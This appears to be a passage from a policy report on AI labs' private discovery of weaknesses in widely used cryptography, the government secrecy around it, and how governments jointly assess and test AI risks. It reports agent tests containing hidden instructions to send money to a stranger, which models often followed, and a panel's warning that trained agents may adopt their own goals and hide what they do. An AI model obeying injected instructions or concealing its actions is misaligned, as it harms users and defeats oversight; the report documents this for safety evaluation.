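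Both can be true, because a weakness may be significant for what it will allow in five years, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. The joint statement also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it would be accurate even if a rich government could break a handful of keys today. But few people read official statements that closely, and people could quote these to justify either panicking or doing nothing.

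Neither text named an algorithm. The NSA's accompanying guidance was more specific but was aimed at classified and military systems. The agency told operators of these systems to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for that use, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies rely on. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not claim anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for equipment that could not yet switch.

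Outside experts immediately searched this list for clues, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the methods flagged in the list that the secret might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from what he called a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people do. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed any of this. If Valsorda is right, the advice gave away part of the secret. That would be hard to avoid in any useful advice, because defenders need to know what to replace, and attackers can use the same information to decide where to look.

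Saying too little also misled readers. The warning came two days after the lattice papers, and many readers assumed that the papers had prompted it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's push as following from Anthropic's results. Matishak and Martin cautioned that the connection was unclear, since the agency had mentioned companies in the plural and left the lattice standards unchanged. The misreading was harmful because someone who thought the government had lost faith in ML-KEM would have put off switching to it, when the government wanted them to switch sooner. One more sentence in the original announcement could have prevented this while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

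### Endorsements and falling prices

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded within hours under a headline advising "urgent action". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. In the remarks that Otto quotes, Horne backed the American advice without claiming that British mathematicians had checked the findings. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and GCHQ has the staff to check them. A statement that they had reproduced the result would have been a second piece of evidence, whereas Horne's endorsement adds little evidence beyond the advisory itself.

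Eight technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) published a joint appeal the same day, urging organisations to follow the guidance. Any of them could have signed it without seeing the findings, because the guidance was sensible whether or not the findings were real. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, went further, saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." His statement is some evidence for the claim because he staked his reputation on it, but a briefing from the people who made the discovery is not an independent check.

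NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement late on 3 December. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old ones. Soghoian noted that this confidence covered the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers, and that NIST did not seem to address the private disclosures. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought readers were making too much of the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

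The warnings alarmed investors. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum lost 15%, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). If a working attack would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else had moved the price, a 20% fall would mean that traders' estimate of the chance of an attack had risen by roughly 20 percentage points. The actual rise was smaller, because some of the fall came from forced sales and from traders selling in fear that others would panic. The fall is not evidence that the weakness is real, since the traders knew no more than anyone else, but it does show how much money a vague warning can cost investors. Google's researchers had worried about this in March, when they attached a zero-knowledge proof to their estimate of a quantum attack.

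### The companies' account and the secret pause

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that cleared up some of the confusion. Researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

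They said they were withholding their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, and the names of the algorithms. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three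 had complied.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had been holding off on cryptography work since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Geo News, also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research in the AI industry and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

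These accounts fit together if the companies know of a method that needs much less computing power than the best published attack, but still too much to use in practice. That would explain "significant" and "not immediate", and also why more computing power might be enough. This is only an inference, and it rests partly on unnamed sources.

### What a skeptic could go on

A bank in São Paulo or a ministry in Jakarta may doubt the warning. It can't see the method, doesn't know which algorithm is affected, and has reason to be wary of the NSA. It can still ask what the people who know the secret have done, and whether they would have done it if the secret were trivial.

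The claim that two companies made separate discoveries is useful evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and neither gains by vouching for the other's mathematics. If both found the same flaw, a mistake is unlikely. But the statement doesn't say that they found the same one, and both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful. Outsiders also have only the companies' word that neither knew of the other's result before finding its own.

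The claim that two laboratories found the weakness within months of each other makes the warning easier to believe, but it also weakens the case for secrecy. If it is true, other laboratories can find the weakness too, which shortens the time that secrecy can protect against it. If three more each have an even chance of finding it within a year, the chance that none of them does is only one in eight.

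The companies' decision to hurry their own migration is stronger evidence because it is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move to post-quantum cryptography. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Economists have studied such costly signals since Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. An action is convincing if someone making a false claim would not find it worth taking.

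In an example with invented numbers, hurrying costs a company $50 million, and being believed is worth $30 million in reputation and influence. Hurrying also saves an expected $200 million in losses if the weakness is real, but nothing if it is trivial. An honest company therefore gains $180 million by hurrying, while a bluffing one loses $20 million. Since a bluffing company would not hurry, a skeptic who sees a company hurrying can conclude that it believes its own warning. But if being believed were worth $80 million, bluffing would pay too, and the skeptic could conclude little from the hurrying. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so an outsider can't assume that the $30 million figure is right.

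The signal has other limits. Every large company will eventually have to make this move because quantum computers threaten the older methods anyway, so only the extra cost of moving quickly counts toward the signal. Google had already set itself a target of 2029 for that reason. So far, the two companies have only made a promise. Outsiders will be able to check part of it in the summer of 2027, because a server and a browser openly negotiate the method whenever they connect, but they won't be able to check the companies' internal systems.

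The pause in research may be the best evidence, though the companies did not present it that way. One of the Reuters sources said it set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A company that wanted to impress the public would have advertised such a sacrifice, but reporters had to uncover it. However, the pause mainly shows that the NSA was worried or wanted control, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill might have agreed in either case.

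### Advice that holds either way

The bank can act before it settles the question. Suppose that moving in 2027 instead of 2030 would cost an extra $2 million, and that an attack exploiting the weakness in the meantime would cost $50 million. Moving early is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 4%. A manager who thinks the warning is probably exaggerated can still reasonably put the chance higher than that.

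The bank might also suspect that the NSA is steering it towards a method the agency can break. The disclosure of 30 November helps to counter that suspicion about the one of 2 December. The review group had just examined Anthropic's new attack on the standards that the NSA was recommending, and it still told people to adopt them. It could reach that conclusion without trusting the agency. A bank that remains suspicious can use a hybrid of old and new methods, which, if built properly, is at least as strong as the better of the two. The bank can therefore verify that the recommended change is reasonably safe, even though it can't verify the reason for making it.

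The hurry is harder to justify without the details. Soghoian compares the likely result to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take down important systems and costs far more than a planned one. An organisation with two engineers also has to decide what to fix first. Key exchange and signatures both use elliptic curves. If the weakness affects key exchange, recorded messages are at risk and the engineers should start with network connections. If it affects signatures, they should start with the software updates that a forger could imitate. Moving from elliptic curves to large RSA keys would be a good stopgap if the weakness were limited to the curves, but a waste of time if RSA were weak as well. The general advice is worth following even if the warning proves false, but organisations need some of the information that the government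 withheld to decide what to fix first.

### The argument over secrecy

Soghoian, an independent security expert, objects most to the fact that the people who could explain the finding are not allowed to. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they talk. The public is left with fragments from people who may or may not be informed. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA.

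Soghoian distrusts the NSA because it both breaks codes and secures communications. A codebreaking agency gains when other people's cryptography stays weak. He asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Giving the agency the proposed first look at new findings would make this worse, because it could use a weakness before anyone else heard of it.

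He also thinks the pause is futile, since foreign companies can do the same research and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds that if researchers can't look for flaws, American consumers, businesses and the government itself may be more exposed. One of the Reuters sources said the government may classify the work of some cryptographers who are not American citizens and forbid them to read it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to Reuters, both companies had already stopped their own research by then.

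The case for secrecy is nonetheless stronger than for most software flaws. A company can often patch a program within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and equipment that nobody can update remotely. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money, skilled staff and advance knowledge, expect the work to take until the first half of 2027. If they had published the code-breaking method on 2 December, every slower organisation would have been exposed for years, and messages that someone had already recorded would have stayed exposed for good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

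Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates the attack method from the name of the algorithm it attacks. No defender needs the method, but almost all would benefit from knowing the algorithm and roughly how much computing power an attack would take. The argument against publishing those two facts is that they would draw rival researchers to the right problem, as Google's announcement in March seems to have done. By the first week of December, though, experts were already discussing elliptic curves in public, so official confirmation would have revealed less than it would have a month earlier, although it could still have helped an attacker who doubted the rumours.

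If the weakness is in RSA or elliptic curves, a company could also prove it by solving a public puzzle. In the 1990s, companies published puzzles for both, with large numbers to factor for RSA and undersized keys to recover for elliptic curves. Anyone can check a solution in moments without learning how the solver found it. A company that solved a puzzle well beyond the public record would convince nearly every cryptographer, though it would have to disclose which algorithm was weak. This would not work if the new method saved effort only on keys too large to attack in practice.

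Failing that, several members of the review group could study the findings under a promise of secrecy and publish a one-page judgment. They could confirm that the result is sound, estimate how urgent it is and recommend what to replace first. The group's stated remit includes advising on how to disclose a break, and it reached a verdict on the lattice papers in two weeks. Skeptics would have to trust the members more than in November, when they could read the papers themselves, but many people who would doubt the NSA would believe Boneh or Heninger.

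### The plan from 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already proposed an early-warning system for AI abilities that could threaten public safety. The idea came from the private reporting of software flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would report evidence to a single clearinghouse, the "coordinator", which would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to study the danger and respond. Some reports might be compulsory and others voluntary. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible.

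| Step in the proposal | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| A finder discovers something dangerous | Anthropic, while testing unreleased models | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| The finder reports it to the coordinator | Drafts to the government and outside cryptographers on 16 November | Private talks with the NSA and CAISI from the summer |
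| The coordinator assesses it and alerts defenders | The review group made the public assessment | Cloudflare received a briefing; the full list is not public |
| Defenders study it and respond | Open papers, and advice to continue the transition | NSA guidance, and faster migration at several companies |

The early steps worked fairly well for the second discovery. The companies came forward without being forced, the government had months of notice, and by VandeHei's account the discovery stayed secret until late November. The NSA spoke sooner than even the companies had expected.

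The system broke down at the third step. The finders reported to an agency that also breaks codes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had wanted a clearinghouse that would direct reports to defenders. It is unclear how much NIST knew. Valsorda, who maintains a library that much internet software depends on, was working out the danger from a list of discouraged algorithms. CAISI, which has no spying mission, had also received the reports, but the government had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing.

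The pause was unintended. Early warning is supposed to prompt more research by defenders, but in this case it seems to have stopped the finders from doing any. The NSA's proposed first look would go further by turning a channel for alerting people into a checkpoint, which would give companies another reason not to search too hard for dangerous capabilities.

The larger difficulty is that too many organizations rely on encryption to warn them all in confidence. When Microsoft found a flaw in DNA screening, a few software makers could fix it for everybody. Here the organizations that need to act include every bank, hospital, phone maker and government that uses the affected methods, most of them outside the United States. The coordinator can brief the largest technology companies in private, and their updates will protect many people without their knowing why. Everyone else will have to rely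 on a public warning, so the coordinator must decide in advance how much to disclose in it. The American agencies' warning of 2 December included the advice but left out the name of the algorithm, the cost of an attack and any outside assessment.

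## Threat assessments written by several governments together

In a shared threat assessment, several parties judge a danger together and accept the judgment as their own. By contrast, Britain's cybersecurity agency endorsed the American warning about encryption within hours, without claiming to have checked the findings. Governments have taken some steps towards shared assessments of AI by commissioning a scientific report and testing models together, and their cybersecurity agencies often publish joint warnings about hackers.

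### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. An independent team wrote it, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of that panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

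The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for handling disagreement over the first edition. The chair tries to get the panel to agree and decides the wording if the members can't. Members who still object to the near-final draft can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. No government can therefore veto a warning, and readers can see who disagreed.

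However, no government has to endorse the report. A disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair. It is therefore more a shared summary of the science than a shared threat assessment. The UN's climate panel gets a firmer commitment from governments by having them approve its summaries line by line, but this is slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for a UN panel on AI, in which an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote.

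Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems can give detailed help with biological weapons and match or beat experts on many relevant tests, but that the effect on the actual risk is very uncertain. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A study of uplift found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that soon became outdated. Some experts think that equipment, controlled materials and difficult laboratory work would still stop most novices.

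The study that found substantial help came from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 4, so the report is not independent evidence for that finding. The report compared the finding with the weaker results and explained why they might differ.

Relying mainly on public evidence limits the report considerably. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that relevant data is often classified, especially about how states use AI, and that testers withhold some results entirely. Researchers also worry about breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, so they often test models on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Readers can't tell how much of the report's uncertainty would remain if the panel had seen the secret results. A few panel members with security clearances could read those results and state only whether the results would raise or lower the public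 estimate.

### What nine institutes learned from testing together

Government AI institutes have also tried producing evidence together. Their group, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

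All of them except the United States took part in the network's third joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The exercise tested AI agents, mainly to learn how to test them rather than to rank them. The report identifies the models only by letters.

Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of personal information and ran the main tests, while the other institutes helped translate the tasks and mark the answers. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%.

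These figures mix safety with competence. An agent that couldn't use its tools to complete an innocent task got a fail, just like one that leaked a password. In Farsi, by contrast, the smaller model looked safer on information leaks than it did in English, and the Canadian testers suspected this was because it was worse at following the hidden instructions. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. Governments that want to know what a model can do therefore have to score its ability separately from its willingness.

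The institutes also disagreed about what counted as harm. They debated, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some human markers gave a verdict even on hard cases, while others marked them as not applicable. Two other AI models marked the same answers. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

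UK AISI led the half on hacking. It worked with the EU's AI Office and Australia to test two open models, E and F, on 40 professional-level problems and 79 from a second set. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each problem, and then each varied a different factor.

The choice of problems affected the success rate more than any other factor examined in the exercise. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, cut Model E's average score on the second set by 39% but hardly affected Model F. This is probably because Model F, unlike Model E, had two other settings that limited randomness. The exercise's closing summary reverses the two models, naming Model F as the one that declined. This error is a good reason for partners to exchange their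 data as well as their conclusions.

Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. The instructions for one problem told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of ten attempts. Signs of faults in the test computers appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A government that received only the scores would have underestimated Model F's capabilities.

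The exercise leaked little because it used mostly public tasks, but for the same reason it provides little evidence about the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that a computer can mark and leaves out agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, the parts skeptical governments would argue about most.

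### A hacking warning from 13 countries

Cybersecurity agencies have more practice issuing joint warnings. On 27 August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published an advisory about Chinese hackers who had broken into telephone and internet companies around the world, a campaign often called Salt Typhoon. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Poland. The advisory contained three kinds of material, some much easier for an outsider to check than others.

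| | What the agencies published | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Internet addresses the hackers had used since 2021, fingerprints of their software and the known flaws they exploited | Search its own network for the same traces |
| Judgment | The hackers worked for the Chinese state, with help from three named companies | Very little |
| Advice | Look for unauthorised changes to routers and patch the listed flaws first | Follow it without accepting the judgment |

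A telephone company in Brazil could therefore find out whether it had been hacked without trusting any of the 13 governments. The agencies warned that some of the addresses were old and that companies should check them before blocking any. They did not name most of the victims or show how they had connected the three companies to Chinese intelligence. Governments can share such details through closed channels.

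An agency can sign a joint advisory after reading an ally's summary, so 13 signatures should not be counted as 13 independent pieces of evidence. A skeptic who thought the claim 10% likely and multiplied the odds by four for every signature would end up at more than seven million to one in its favor, which is far too certain. The Dutch intelligence services handled this well when they announced, the day after one advisory came out, that they had confirmed part of the American findings with their own intelligence. Each signatory could state whether it had checked the evidence, reviewed someone else's analysis or only endorsed the advice.

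This format would suit AI break-ins, where victims have logs to search. It is harder to apply to a model's ability to help make a pathogen, which leaves no traces on anyone's network until somebody uses it, so a partner would need to test the model instead.

### How far this can reach rivals

The United States belongs to the testing network but didn't nominate anyone to the panel for the 2026 safety report, while China nominated someone but is not in the network. China would have trouble seeing the network as neutral, since NIST's February 2026 account of CAISI's work there includes the aim to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence."

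The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes scientists from both countries among its 40 members. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) notes that none of them has to agree with every point. The panel can give Washington and Beijing a common text to argue about, but neither government has to accept its conclusions. (The nuclear inspectors, by comparison, report to a board of governments that can declare a country in breach.)

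*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which work would be safest to share. It warns that joint research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that two areas may be particularly suitable: methods for verifying claims about AI, and common protocols. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities are riskier because the questions can themselves contain national security secrets.

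Rivals have shared work of this kind before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Another of their examples, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, is closer to what sharing evidence about AI would need. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure the size of underground nuclear tests. Each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site, and both measured one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. They did not have to share a weapon design or trust each other's equipment. The results helped them agree on stricter verification for a treaty they had signed in 1974, and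 the treaty came into force in 1990.

American and Chinese researchers still write papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, including papers on AI safety. Their governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a promise they could make without sharing evidence about what any model can do.

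### Slow and watered-down warnings

A report that dozens of people must accept takes a long time to write. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack that no earlier model had finished, so the chapter on cyberattacks was out of date within about two months of publication. The team had issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025 to reduce this problem, but an annual report is still better suited to establishing what experts agree on than to giving urgent warnings.

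The UN panel has shown that a group can move faster when its subject is narrow. It published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the event. By then the companies and outside researchers had made much of the evidence public, which must have helped.

The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The panel distinguished the immediate lesson, that basic security practices had been overlooked, from the graver concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

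Consensus can also weaken a text in less obvious ways. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the panel tried to be neutral in its July report and so adopted a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it. This seems a fair criticism of the wording, though Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

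Requiring every expert to agree weakens a joint assessment. Suppose nine experts think there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and a tenth thinks the chance is 2%. The strongest statement all ten can sign is that the chance is at least 2%, which would alarm hardly anyone. Publishing all ten estimates would be quicker and would show readers that most of the group is worried. Readers could then ask the tenth expert why they disagree.

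### Keeping joint tests from leaking abilities

Joint testing can also teach a partner how to make its own models more dangerous. The test questions can leak information, but the techniques for getting a model's best performance may be more useful to a rival because they work on other models and tasks. Members of the testing network haven't settled what to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. ISED suggests that results describing ways around a model's safeguards could be sent securely to the model's developer or to the network's members, but that would not help with a rival outside the network.

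The network's guide offers a partial solution by separating how testers mark answers from how they obtain them. Partners should always mark answers by the same rules, but they may each prompt a model differently if they want to know the most it can do. Two rivals could therefore agree on the marking rules without sharing their prompting techniques.

With this arrangement, a government could cheat by testing its own model half-heartedly to make it look safe. Each side should therefore disclose how hard it tried, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and the hours its experts spent. Those figures reveal much less than the techniques. Ideally both sides would test the same model. An open model would do for a first attempt, since anyone can download it and neither side would have to share secrets.

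### Agreeing on the test before anyone knows the result

Two governments could combine these methods in the following way:

1. They agree on a narrow question, such as whether a particular model can take over a simulated company network without human help.
2. They agree on the tasks, the marking rules and the minimum effort, and try everything on a harmless model first. This is when they would find a wrong file name or a disagreement about what counts as success.
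3. They fix the threshold and the number of attempts, and decide how far apart two results can be before they count as a disagreement.
4. They agree on what the words in their joint statement will mean.
5. Each tests the model separately, with its own staff and computers, and publishes a hash of its results.
6. They exchange the results, investigate any large gap and publish both sets of scores, along with any dissent.

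The third step matters because honest testers often get different results by chance. If a model succeeds half the time and each side makes ten attempts, their success counts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Without a rule agreed in advance, each side could accuse the other of cheating.

The fourth step is necessary because even close allies use the same words differently. These are the official scales of American and British intelligence, with that of the UN's climate panel for comparison:

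| Term | American intelligence | British intelligence | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |

A 60% probability is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist, so the partners need a shared scale for probability. They also need a separate scale for confidence, which describes how good the evidence is, because a government can have high confidence that a danger is unlikely.

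Two governments can act together even if their final estimates differ. Suppose one puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 50% and the other puts it at 10%. Each runs an independent test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

| Result | The worried government's estimate | The skeptical government's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests raise the alarm | 94% | 64% |
| One does and the other doesn't | 50% | 10% |
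| Neither does | 6% | 0.7% |

If two governments had agreed to act whenever both put the danger above 60%, two tests indicating danger would be enough for them to act, even though their estimates would still differ by 30 points. If only one test indicated danger, neither government would have reason to change its mind, and they would need another test. A flaw in a shared task can mislead both governments, so each should also run a few private tasks that the other has not seen.
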